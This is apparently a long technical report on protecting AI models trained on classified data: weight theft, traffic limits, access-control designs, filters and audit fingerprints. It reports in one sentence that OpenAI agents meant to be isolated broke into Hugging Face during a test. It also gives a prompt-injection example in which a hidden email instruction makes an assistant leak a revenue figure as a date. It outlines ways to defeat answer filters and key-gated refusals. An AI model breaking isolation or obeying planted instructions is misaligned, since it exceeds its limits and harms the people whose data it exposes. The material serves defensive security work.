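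The full version of FlexOlmo had 37 billion weights and used four of its eight modules for each token. The "restricted" sets were stand-ins such as news, code and Reddit posts, so the experiment does not show how the design performs on intelligence reports. In a smaller test with four modules, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing, and 51.5 with about twice as much, which let it train on as much data as FlexOlmo. Keeping the data apart therefore lowered performance a little.

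When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) says that contributors can deactivate their data at any time. This depends on the operator of the combined model, who has a copy of every module and could ignore the request. An owner could enforce a withdrawal by encrypting its module and releasing the key only to an enclave, though the enclave would have the same weakness to physical attack.

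The modules can also leak their training data. Shi and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten attempts came close to the original text. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a model trained only on mathematics, 0.7% from FlexOlmo with its mathematics module, and 0.1% from a model that had never seen the documents. They advise owners of sensitive data to train with differential privacy.

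The router can leak information too. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that a FlexOlmo owner shares a vector averaged entirely from its private documents. The vector would not reveal individual reports, but it might show, for example, that a compartment deals with submarines, which could itself be secret. MetaMoE reduces this risk by mixing public documents into the average.

FlexOlmo's modules are large, so a model with dozens of them would need a lot of hardware. Pirchert and colleagues replaced six of them with low-rank versions. This cut the total from 33.3 billion weights to 10.75 billion and raised the average score from 45.5 to 47.2, although the mathematics module got worse on its own. The best rank was 512 or higher for four of the six modules. In their medical experiments, Bossy and colleagues could recover about half of the repeated records at ranks of 256 and above, so the smaller modules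 are not necessarily safer.

The work is part of Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops Danish language models. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the project hopes to use data that hospitals, universities and public bodies cannot share. FlexOlmo suits such groups because its base model is public. A vendor with a closed model would have to give the base weights to every data owner, or let the owners train their modules inside enclaves.

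### Government, vendor and shared custody compared

In the table, shared custody means the strongest combination of these designs, in which an independent host runs the model in an enclave and the agency and the vendor each hold a key.

| Question | Government custody | Vendor custody | Shared custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the file? | Agency staff and contractors who run the machines | The vendor, or the host it works with | The host, but the copy is useless without both keys or a physical attack |
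| Who can read the secrets? | Users, through the model's answers, and agency staff with access to the file | Users, and vendor or host staff with access to the file or the answers | Users, and anyone who breaks into the enclave |
| Who can change the model? | The agency, if its licence allows, but it depends on the vendor for new base models | The vendor, although a classified host may have to approve each new version | Both sides together, since both must approve new weights and software |
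| Who can stop its use? | The agency; the vendor can only withhold updates and support | Whoever runs the machines, usually the vendor or its host | Either side by withholding its key at the next start, or the host by switching off the machine |
| What happens when the contract ends? | The agency still has the file but may lose the right to run it | The vendor normally deletes the file, and the agency has to trust that no copy remains | Either side can make the stored file unusable by destroying every copy of its key, unless the contract provides for a handover |

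## Protecting the weights from theft

Under any form of custody, the weights are stored in a file that a thief might copy. The protection they need depends mainly on who might try to steal them. A hospital that fears criminals needs less protection than an intelligence agency whose adversaries may keep trying for years.

### Who might take the file

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model. Outside intruders often don't need new methods. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that lets them control a device remotely.

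An insider already has some access to the file and knows how the custodian protects it. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and the Miqu model leaked through a customer's employee.

Intelligence services can use all the same methods and can also recruit staff, break into buildings and stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare the most serious state operations to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

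Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In December 2022, they targeted PyTorch, a widely used AI library, through a malicious package called torchtriton, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Attackers can also exploit the access a supplier already has. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The incident shows how access can spread beyond the people a company has approved, although reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights.

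Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because the agents act autonomously inside the systems they work on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, as the evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

### RAND's five security levels

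RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption, access logs |
| 2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a separate system |
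| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A central store, approval by several people, software that hinders copying |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, secure enclaves |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND designed the levels for leading commercial models, which are valuable for their capabilities. It assumed that their weights would take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice, and it did not address how to protect training data. A small model fine-tuned on intelligence reports might have no commercial value and still need level 5, because a foreign intelligence service would want the secrets in it.

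The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Much of the later work on level 5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to enable US laboratories to switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, is the group's first detailed set of requirements. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and more secure chips, so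 that laboratories could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft puts the weights on a small inner network within a larger isolated one. Machines on the inner network run only code that staff have tested and signed, and nobody can write or try out programs there. AI agents have to run their experiments outside the inner network.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough to keep out people recruited by a state. An agency with access to government clearances has an advantage in vetting. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's original report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

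### Which levels the laboratories claim

Leading laboratories seldom say which security level they have reached, and none appears to claim level 5. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had implemented level 2. OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risks but did not say which attackers it could stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 in 2026, but this is a commentator's estimate.

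The companies planned stronger security than they claimed to have. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic's policy included a future standard, ASL-4, to protect weights from theft by states, while DeepMind planned only as far as level 4. The article expresses doubt that either company was on track to carry out its plans.

These claims and plans concern the companies' own systems. Claude Gov and OpenAI's models for the Pentagon run in classified data centres with separate accreditation, so a vendor's general security level does not reliably indicate how secure the models are there.

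### Few copies, encryption and two-person approval

The simplest control is to keep the weights on a few dedicated servers and forbid copies elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that AI researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops. This control prevents a thief from finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection, but it does not stop someone with permission to use the servers, or an intruder who takes over that person's account.

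RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have permission to copy the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software can make a cut more practical, because many engineers only need to run or test a model and can do so through an interface that does not let them copy it.

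The restricted training data needs the same protection as the fine-tuned weights, because a thief who can steal the data from a less secure server doesn't need to extract it from the model.

Encryption at rest, which means encrypting the file in storage, protects the weights from someone who steals a drive or an administrator who can read the storage but has no key. It doesn't protect them from an intruder who controls the server running the model and can copy the decrypted weights from memory. Secure enclaves address this problem, although someone with physical access to the machine may still defeat them.

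Two-person approval prevents anyone from copying, moving or decrypting the weights without a colleague's agreement. The custodian can enforce it by giving each person part of a key. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, at least one of the two people must have the highest of five staff clearance levels.

The benefit depends on how many people have access. If each authorised person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, a group of 20 has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of including at least one corrupt person, but only about a 0.02% chance of including at least two. For a group of 200, these chances rise to 18% and 1.7%.

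In practice, the chances of compromising each of the two approvers are not independent, since a foreign service that has recruited one employee can ask that person to suggest another. An intruder might also steal two people's passwords, or a busy colleague might approve a request without checking it. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder, but the two-person rule still doesn't cover actions that the custodian forgot to include, such as restoring a backup.

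### Isolated networks

A network with no outside connection keeps out remote intruders, and malware inside it cannot send the weights directly to an outside server. But staff still have to bring in updates and new data, which can carry malware. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably reached its isolated target on a USB drive.

The SL5 draft requires incoming data to wait in a physically separate area until software has screened it, with human review of suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current screening can't reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to manipulate a model.

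A computer's radio emissions and small changes in its power use can also reveal what it is processing. The draft therefore calls for shielded rooms with filtered power and no wireless devices. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that outside classified sites, data centre standards rarely require enough protection against such emissions.

Isolation does not prevent an insider from carrying the weights out on a portable drive or memory card, so level 5 also requires supervised access and rigorous inspection of devices.

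### Limits on outgoing traffic

A custodian can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If hardware enforces the limit, an intruder who takes over all the software still can't exceed it. At 1 megabit per second, copying out a 140-gigabyte model takes about 13 days, which gives security staff time to notice, but copying out an 84-megabyte adapter takes only 11 minutes.

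A lower limit on outgoing data would help, but it must still let the model's answers through. Suppose 1,000 analysts each receive 50 answers of about 300 words, or 1,800 bytes, in an eight-hour day. Those answers total 90 megabytes, an average of 25,000 bits per second.

| File | At 1 megabit per second | At 25,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 billion weights (140 GB) | 13 days | 519 days |
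| The same model compressed to four bits per weight (35 GB) | 3.2 days | 130 days |
| Adapter (84 MB) | 11 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Ten thousand reports (30 MB) | 4 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 300 agents' names (6 kB) | 0.05 seconds | 2 seconds |

One day's legitimate answers take up more space than the adapter, so a limit on volume alone cannot prevent theft of the adapter and still let the analysts work. A thief who disguised the adapter as answers and used only 1% of the daily traffic would need about 93 working days to send it. At that rate, sending the full model would take more than 600 years.

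RAND's experts debated such limits heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the figures, both groups could be right, but about different files. Thiergart and colleagues make the limit central to their draft, but state that it assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that other controls are necessary where they are not. An adapter trained on restricted data does not meet this assumption, so it needs those other controls.

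The custodian can make the adapter harder to steal by merging it into the base model and destroying the separate file. A thief then has to send the whole model out of the network or first subtract the base model from it inside the network. Subtracting it requires running a program on a machine with access to the weights, which is much harder if the machines accept only signed code. But after the merge, the agency and the vendor can no longer hold separate parts of the model.

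Merging doesn't protect a secret short enough to fit in a sentence. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which some of the know-how behind AI models can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A traffic limit protects the model as a whole, but a single answer can still reveal an agent's name.

### What government rules already require

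Classified facilities already have many of the physical controls that level 5 requires. The SL5 draft takes its building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which covers rooms where US agencies handle compartmented information. These rules require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

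The draft is stricter than the rules for ordinary classified facilities in one respect. It requires hardened or alarmed conduits for all traffic from the inner network that leaves the protected area, whereas those rules require them only for cables that carry unencrypted data. RAND's level 5 also requires many measures besides Top Secret protection, so a data centre accredited for Top Secret work does not automatically meet it.

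The Pentagon's main guidance on securing AI systems, a July 2025 guide (DoD, 2025), recommends encrypting stored models, blocking unapproved network connections, and requiring two people to approve changes. It mentions isolated training networks only as an option. Each part of the department decides which controls are appropriate, and the guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation.

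Under the guide, the machines and software that run a model need formal authorisation, but the model itself needs only a security assessment. Adding a model to an approved system therefore typically requires no new authorisation unless the risk changes. Replacing a general model with one fine-tuned on thousands of secret reports should count as such a change, even if the rest of the system stays the same. The guide partly supports this reading, because it advises officials to review a system's outputs regularly and decide whether the system belongs in a higher security category.

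NIST is preparing more detailed advice as overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including the adaptation of language models. The title changed in October 2026 after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

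The latest text NIST has published in the series is still an outline from January (NIST, 2026). NIST starts with predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down, and assumes that a security failure would do only moderate harm. The outline's example controls include preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, but it sets no traffic limit. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027. Its guidelines do not automatically apply to national security systems, although the Pentagon draws its own controls from the same catalogue.

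The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, including model weights. The framework must deal with insider threats, supply chains and theft, but the act leaves the choice of controls largely to the Pentagon. A framework that protected weights according to a model's size or general ability would miss the small adapters that may hold the most sensitive data.

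### Copying by imitation

A thief can also rebuild a model without ever touching its file. In copying by imitation, a hostile use of distillation, someone:

1. sends the model a large number of varied questions;
2. saves each question *x* with the model's answer *a*;
3. trains another model to give the same answers.

The training works like ordinary fine-tuning. It minimises

L = −Σ log *q*(*a* | *x*)

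where *q*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the new model gives to the original's answer, and the sum covers all the saved pairs. Some services also return the probability of each possible next word. These probabilities tell the imitator much more than the text alone, so a custodian should withhold them.

Encryption, isolation and two-person approval protect the weights file, but someone can train a model to imitate the original using only the answers it gives users. Traffic limits also help little. In the example of the 1,000 analysts, 100,000 answers total 180 megabytes, which takes 24 minutes to send out at 1 megabit per second.

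Guo and Tomlinson describe imitation as a form of intellectual property theft, often carried out through large-scale automated queries, and cite cases that Anthropic has reported. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of such attacks was very uncertain. A copy is usually weaker than the original outside the subjects that the queries covered, so a thief who wants a leading model's full abilities has good reason to steal the weights instead.

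Training a copy on the model's answers is also an inefficient way to steal a particular secret. The copy will usually not contain a name that never appears in those answers, and someone who can get the model to reveal the name has no need to train a copy. The greater danger is that the copy can pick up patterns the model has learned from many reports, such as a navy's habits, even if no answer quotes a report.

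A limit on each account's questions, which RAND introduces at level 3, slows imitation. An analyst restricted to 50 questions a day would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to collect 100,000 answers, but an intruder with 40 analysts' passwords would need 50 days.

On an isolated network, only a user, someone with a user's password, or someone who has obtained stored answers can train an imitation of the model. A log of questions and answers can be used directly as a training set, and the 1,000 analysts would produce 100,000 examples in two days. The custodian should therefore guard the log as closely as the weights.

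## Deciding who may query the model

Protecting the weights file from theft does not prevent leaks through the model's ordinary users. An agency deciding who may query the model faces the dilemma described in German's article, in which a model contains either too much information or too little. The agency has to choose the training data and the users together, because each report it adds to the training data may exclude someone from using the model.

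### The strict rule

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a formal model of military secrecy for the US Air Force. In it, every document and every user has a label with two parts: a level ℓ, such as Secret, and a set of compartments *C*. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments:

(ℓ₁, *C*₁) ≥ (ℓ₂, *C*₂) if ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ and *C*₁ ⊇ *C*₂

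A user may read a document only if the user's label dominates the document's label. A program that has read a document may write only to places whose labels also dominate the document's, so it cannot pass secrets to people who aren't cleared to read them.

Training software reads every document in the training set and writes the weights. The label of the weights therefore has to dominate the labels of all the documents. The lowest label that does so is their least upper bound:

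label(model) = (highest ℓᵢ, *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ)

A user may query the model only if cleared for its whole label. The label carries the highest classification level of any training source, as in derivative classification, and the compartments of all the sources. Suppose an agency trains a model on Secret reports about submarines and Top Secret reports about missiles, each from its own compartment. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance and access to only the missile compartment may read all the missile reports but may not query the model.

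Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) reached the same rule for companies. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, they argue that a fine-tuned model should be available only to users who may read every document in its training set, because all other defences work only some of the time.

The rule can exclude almost everyone. If each compartment is open to 30% of an agency's 1,000 analysts, chosen independently, only about 27 analysts could query a model trained on three compartments. With ten compartments, probably none could. Real clearances overlap more than this, but a model trained on a whole archive would still have very few users.

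The agency could instead train a separate model for every combination of compartments. For compartments A, B and C, it would need seven models: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. In general, *n* compartments would require 2ⁿ − 1 models.

| Compartments | Models for every combination | Models trained on any one compartment | Storage at 140 GB per full model | Storage at 84 MB per adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
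| 3 | 7 | 4 | 980 GB | 588 MB |
| 10 | 1,023 | 512 | 143 TB | 86 GB |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 | 147 PB | 88 TB |

With one adapter for every combination of ten compartments, storage would be easy, but removing a single report could mean retraining 512 adapters. In practice, the agency needs adapters only for the combinations its staff hold, and there can't be more of those than users.

Bhatt and colleagues look for a group of users and a set of documents such that every user may read every document, and score each choice by multiplying the number of users by the number of documents. A model for 400 people trained on 2,000 documents scores 800,000, while one for 50 people trained on 10,000 documents scores 500,000. Finding the best choice is very hard in general, so their software starts from the existing access lists. For each list, it collects the documents open to everyone on it and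 adds any other users who may read all of those documents. It then keeps the choice with the highest score. Microsoft offers a version of this method in its Copilot Tuning product. The score treats all documents as equally valuable, which would suit an intelligence agency badly, although Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding weights for importance.

### One adapter per compartment

An agency with ten compartments could train ten adapters on one frozen base model and switch them on according to each user's permissions. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Johns Hopkins University. For each query, the software ranks the adapters by how closely their training data matches the query, rules out those the user may not use, and runs the base model with the highest-ranked one left.

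Fleshman and colleagues treated 21 websites as compartments and tested how well the models predicted the second half of a document from the first. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Base model | Best adapter, all permitted | Best adapter, the document's own one forbidden | Best two adapters averaged, all permitted |
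|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

This barrier is outside the model. The forbidden adapter is not used in the calculation, so users cannot extract its contents, however they word the question. Secrets can still leak if someone files a report in the wrong compartment or forgets to update a permission.

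The last column shows that, for three of the four models, averaging two adapters gave worse results than using a single adapter other than the document's own. Simple averaging would therefore work badly for analysts cleared for several compartments.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to serve users who have access to several datasets: averaging the adapters' outputs as the model runs, merging the adapters beforehand, and training a new adapter on the combined data. One test used about 4,000 factual questions on ten subjects and measured how much more often a Llama model gave the exact answer with the right adapters than with the wrong ones. For users with access to two subjects, the gap was 59 percentage points with combined training, 20 with averaging and 18 with merging. Averaging failed completely beyond two subjects. Combined training works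 best, but covering every possible combination of n datasets again requires 2ⁿ − 1 adapters.

Splitting the data also leaves less for each adapter to learn from. On new questions from the same set, a single adapter trained on all ten subjects gave the exact answer 17% of the time, and separate adapters 2%. The loss disappeared on a set of about 46,000 news articles in four categories, where the figures were 17% for the single adapter and 18% for the separate ones. A small compartment may therefore have too few reports to train a useful adapter.

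More recent designs combine compartments better. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) merges the responses of several permitted adapters according to their relevance, and it matches or exceeds the best earlier mixing methods.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a removable module for each subject while training the base model. One training run with four modules yields 16 possible combinations. In a model with 800 million weights, switching on all four modules did not reduce performance on virology, whereas adding several LoRA adapters together did.

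The modules also worked better than adapters when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, then measured how well the model still performed on a subject after they switched off the module or adapter for it. Matching that performance took 60% of ordinary training for the model with modules and 85% for the one with adapters. The adapter figure was higher because unlabelled text had gone into the adapters' shared base model.

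Under the strict rule, however, the modules do not separate compartments. In the main experiment, text on the restricted subjects also changed the shared weights about half the time, so the shared weights would need the label of the whole training set. Such changes may be acceptable when limiting a general skill such as virology, the research's purpose, but not when hiding an agent's name. An agency would have to stop restricted text from changing the shared weights, which would probably reduce the model's performance.

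### Models trained to check a credential

Another approach puts all the knowledge in one set of weights and trains the model to withhold some of it from users without the right credential. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a secret key of ten random tokens, placed in the instructions before the user's question. It trained the model to prefer a full answer to a protected question when the key was present and a refusal when it was absent.

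In one test, Liu and colleagues protected 400 questions about 20 invented authors. Their Llama 3 model behaved correctly in 94.75% of cases, but most of the test consisted of unprotected questions. The detailed scores give a better idea of the leaks. The model should have answered 4,000 times and did so in 95.3% of those cases, or 3,812 times. Those permitted answers made up 98.88% of all its answers, so it also gave about

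3,812 ÷ 0.9888 − 3,812 ≈ 43

answers that it should have refused. That is about 11% of the 400 protected questions asked without the key. The same calculation gives 17% for the smaller Llama 2 model, 1% for the larger one, and about 0.5% when the Llama 3 model had to protect the whole subject of medicine. A broad subject seems easier to recognise than a particular person, but an agency needs to protect particular people.

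Liu and colleagues also tried wrong keys of three lengths, and the models refused every protected question. This result is hard to reconcile with the leaks that occurred when no key was given. Guessing keys is the only attack they tested. A user might write a prompt that gets the model to ignore its training, or someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing, much as researchers have restored knowledge that unlearning had hidden.

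A shared key can also leak, and replacing it means retraining the model. In *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, software adds a subtle signal to each query to show whether the user is authorised, so users do not handle a key. *Permit* (2026) describes enforcing permissions by adjusting the model's internal representations as it generates text. These methods still depend on the model behaving as intended, because the weights that produce every answer contain the secrets.

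In the simplest version, Jayaraman and colleagues put a tag such as "use domain 1" before each training example and each question, but it had little effect on the models. An audit to identify the active subject from a model's responses had average AUC scores between 0.50 and 0.59, close to guessing. With separate adapters, the scores were at least 0.93 on four of the five datasets.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines a key with separate adapters. A small trained component selects an adapter based only on the first token of a request, so nothing the user writes later can change the choice. Without a valid key, it selects an adapter that hides personal details. It chose correctly every time in tests on models with up to 8 billion weights. A stolen key works until someone revokes it. For an agency that already has a login system, a table matching users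 to adapters would do the same job and be easier to check.

### Filters on answers

A filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that seem to contain a secret. It runs outside the model, but it works only if it detects the secret, so it is a much less reliable barrier than a switched-off adapter. Bhatt and colleagues point out that ordinary filters look for patterns such as identity numbers and cannot determine whether an answer came from documents that the user may not read.

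Users are more likely to get past a filter if they ask repeatedly. If the filter catches 99% of the answers that reveal a certain name, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing the name. A user could also ask for the name in code or one letter at a time. Someone with a list of 1,000 possible agents could identify the right one with ten yes-or-no questions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and none of the answers would need to contain a name.

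A second AI model could check the meaning of each answer against the user's permissions. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested a two-step design of this kind in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, using questions about databases with realistic access rules. Such a checker might catch a paraphrase that a pattern filter would miss, but it is also a language model, and the paper found that language models often give unrestricted answers regardless of the user's role.

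*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici) limits the probability of each word before the model chooses it. The method trains two models on documents with different access levels and combines their predictions so that the lower probability sets the limit. If one model has learned an agent's name and gives it a 90% chance, while the other was not trained on it and gives it one in a million, the name will almost never appear. The combined model can still produce general language because both models have learned it. The method would not protect a name that appeared in both training sets, so the agency would first have to find every document that mentions it.

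Filters are most useful against accidents. When a filter blocks an agent's name from the answer to an innocent question, the analyst who asked will probably not try 99 more times. A custodian should add filters to a stronger barrier but not rely on them to separate compartments.

### Permissions checked at each lookup

Retrieval, like separate adapters, enforces access control outside the model, as long as the software checks the user's permissions before passing any retrieved text to the model. If the software retrieves everything and instructs the model not to reveal some of it, access control again depends on the model's behaviour.

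Retrieval handles combinations of compartments without any training. A user cleared for three of ten searches only those three. If the user loses access to one of them, the next search leaves it out.

The system restricts access only as well as the permissions it relies on. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Microsoft's Copilot let some customers' employees read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Poorly set permissions often go unnoticed until a good search tool makes the files easy to find. An agency should therefore check its access lists before it connects a model to them.

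Retrieval also limits how much a model can use at once. Fleshman and colleagues trained each adapter on more than 50 million tokens on average, far more than would fit in a prompt. The search may miss an important document, and long prompts make answers slower and more expensive.

If an agency combines retrieval with a fine-tuned model, the strict rule still applies to the weights, no matter how carefully the software checks document permissions.

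### Permitted answers that add up to a secret

A user can sometimes combine permitted answers to learn something the model may not reveal. Suppose a hospital's model may give researchers totals but no information about individuals. A researcher asks how many patients on a ward have HIV, and the answer is four. The researcher then asks how many of those four arrived before Monday, and the answer is three. If only one patient on the ward arrived on Monday or later, the researcher now knows that patient's diagnosis.

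Facts can be more sensitive together than separately, which security officers call aggregation. The least upper bound of the training data's labels is therefore only a minimum label for a model. Nobody can review all the possible combinations in advance, because a thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

A custodian can block known combinations by keeping a record of what each user has seen. Banks use a similar rule, known as a Chinese wall, to prevent conflicts of interest. An adviser who has opened one client's files may no longer open a competitor's. Similarly, an agency could let an analyst see either a submarine's fuel deliveries or its crew's leave dates, but not both if together they reveal when it will sail. This doesn't stop two analysts from each asking for one half and sharing what they learn.

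Retrieval has an advantage here, because the software can record which documents contributed to each answer. If a fine-tuned model reveals a connection it learned in training, the log will contain the answer but not the reports it came from. Retrieval also makes aggregation faster, because a user can have a model compare hundreds of permitted documents in minutes.

### Agents that act with a user's rights

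An AI agent that reads files and sends messages for a user usually has that user's permissions. Bhatt and colleagues show how an outsider could exploit this without any access to the user's files. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the text to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, so Bob learns the revenue.

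The usual checks on Alice succeed because she may read the revenue figure, and a filter on the answer would find only a date. Bhatt and colleagues therefore have the system check the permissions of everyone involved. When the assistant writes to Bob, it may use only documents that both Alice and Bob may read, unless Alice explicitly agrees to an exception. It may use a fine-tuned model only if both of them may also read all of that model's training data. Otherwise, it uses a general public model.

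Bell and LaPadula's rule about writing leads to the same result. The system can give an agent a label that rises with every document it reads, and let it write only to people and places cleared for that label. But an agent that works all day may read something from every compartment, after which it can write to almost nobody. Starting a new agent for each task, with access only to the files that task requires, avoids most of this problem, as long as the new agent doesn't inherit the old one's notes.

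### Facts to look up and skills to learn

If retrieval enforces permissions so much better, an agency may have no reason to train on secrets. The retrieval companies that German describes use this argument to sell their products. In April 2026 one of them, Ask Sage, had subscribers in 14,000 teams at 27 US government agencies. Much of the subscribers' work is summarising documents, drafting text and filling in compliance forms, and a general model with access to the right documents is probably enough for that.

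Bhatt and colleagues regard retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning. They cite a study of agriculture in which fine-tuning gave a model specialised knowledge more effectively. They also note that a fine-tuned model is cheaper to run because it needs shorter prompts. Microsoft sells fine-tuning, so both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it.

The best argument for training is that it can teach a model skills. An experienced imagery analyst can tell a real missile launcher from a decoy by its shadow, the marks on the ground and the vehicles nearby. A retrieval system could give a model a manual on decoys and a few labelled pictures, but analysts learn to do this by looking at thousands of images, and a model would probably have to as well.

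This does not show that the images must be secret, because a model could learn most of the skill from commercial satellite pictures. Classified images might still matter because they are sharper or show equipment that never appears in commercial ones.

Such a model also needs to reveal much less than a chatbot. If it can only assign an image to one of 20 categories, each answer carries at most log₂ 20 (about 4.3) bits and cannot contain a sentence from a report. Under the strict rule, its users would still need clearance for all its training images, but the agency could train it on a single compartment and keep facts such as names and locations in a retrieval library.

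Before training on secret images, the agency could train one model on commercial pictures, give it access to the classified manuals through retrieval, and compare it with cleared analysts on a set of classified test images. If the model did nearly as well as the analysts, training on secret images would add risk and improve the model little. If it did much worse, the agency would know which kinds of secret image to add and could add only those.

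## Auditing custody and enforcing the rules

Limits on who may copy or query a model work only if someone can check that the custodian follows them. An auditor can establish a lot about the copies a custodian has registered, but much less about copies made in secret.

### Inventories and their limits

A custody audit usually starts with an inventory that lists each approved copy, the machine that holds it, the person responsible and the file's cryptographic hash. The auditor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list, and can also search the custodian's other drives for files with the same hash. This search will find a forgotten backup if it is an exact copy.

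A thief can defeat this search by changing a single number. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into 256 bits, and even the smallest change to the file alters about half of them. If someone adds 0.0001 to one of a model's 70 billion weights, the model's answers stay practically the same, but its hash no longer matches the original. Compressing the file or saving it in another format also changes the hash.

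Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted in 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, he similarly disguised documents by pasting material from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs before uploading them, so the uploads did not match the originals.

An auditor who obtains a suspect file can compare its weights with those of the original model. Two unrelated 4,096-by-4,096 tables of weights typically have a correlation of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, so a correlation of 0.9 would be overwhelming evidence of a common origin.

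This comparison can also fail if the thief reorders the model's internal units. Swapping two units in one table and making the matching swap in the next moves thousands of weights to new positions without changing any of the model's answers. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint based on the singular values and eigenvalues of a model's tables, which measure the strength of the patterns in them. Reordering a table's rows and columns does not change its singular values.

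A fingerprint of the whole model may identify only its base model. If an agency fine-tuned a public model such as Llama, thousands of models that were not copied from the agency's will still closely resemble it because they come from the same base. The auditor should subtract the public base weights from both the suspect model and the agency's, then compare the two differences, Δ*W*.

### Fingerprints in a model's answers

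Auditors often cannot get the suspect file because it is running behind a website. Some fingerprints can be checked just by sending prompts to the model. The owner either trains the model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt or finds a prompt that already produces an unusual reply, then sends that prompt to the suspect service to see if the reply matches.

Suppose an owner plants 20 secret prompts, each with a random six-digit number as its reply. There are 1,140 ways to choose three prompts out of 20, so the chance that an unrelated model would get three of the numbers right is about 1,140 × 10⁻¹⁸, or one in 900 trillion. The owner can therefore identify a stolen model even if most of the fingerprints have disappeared.

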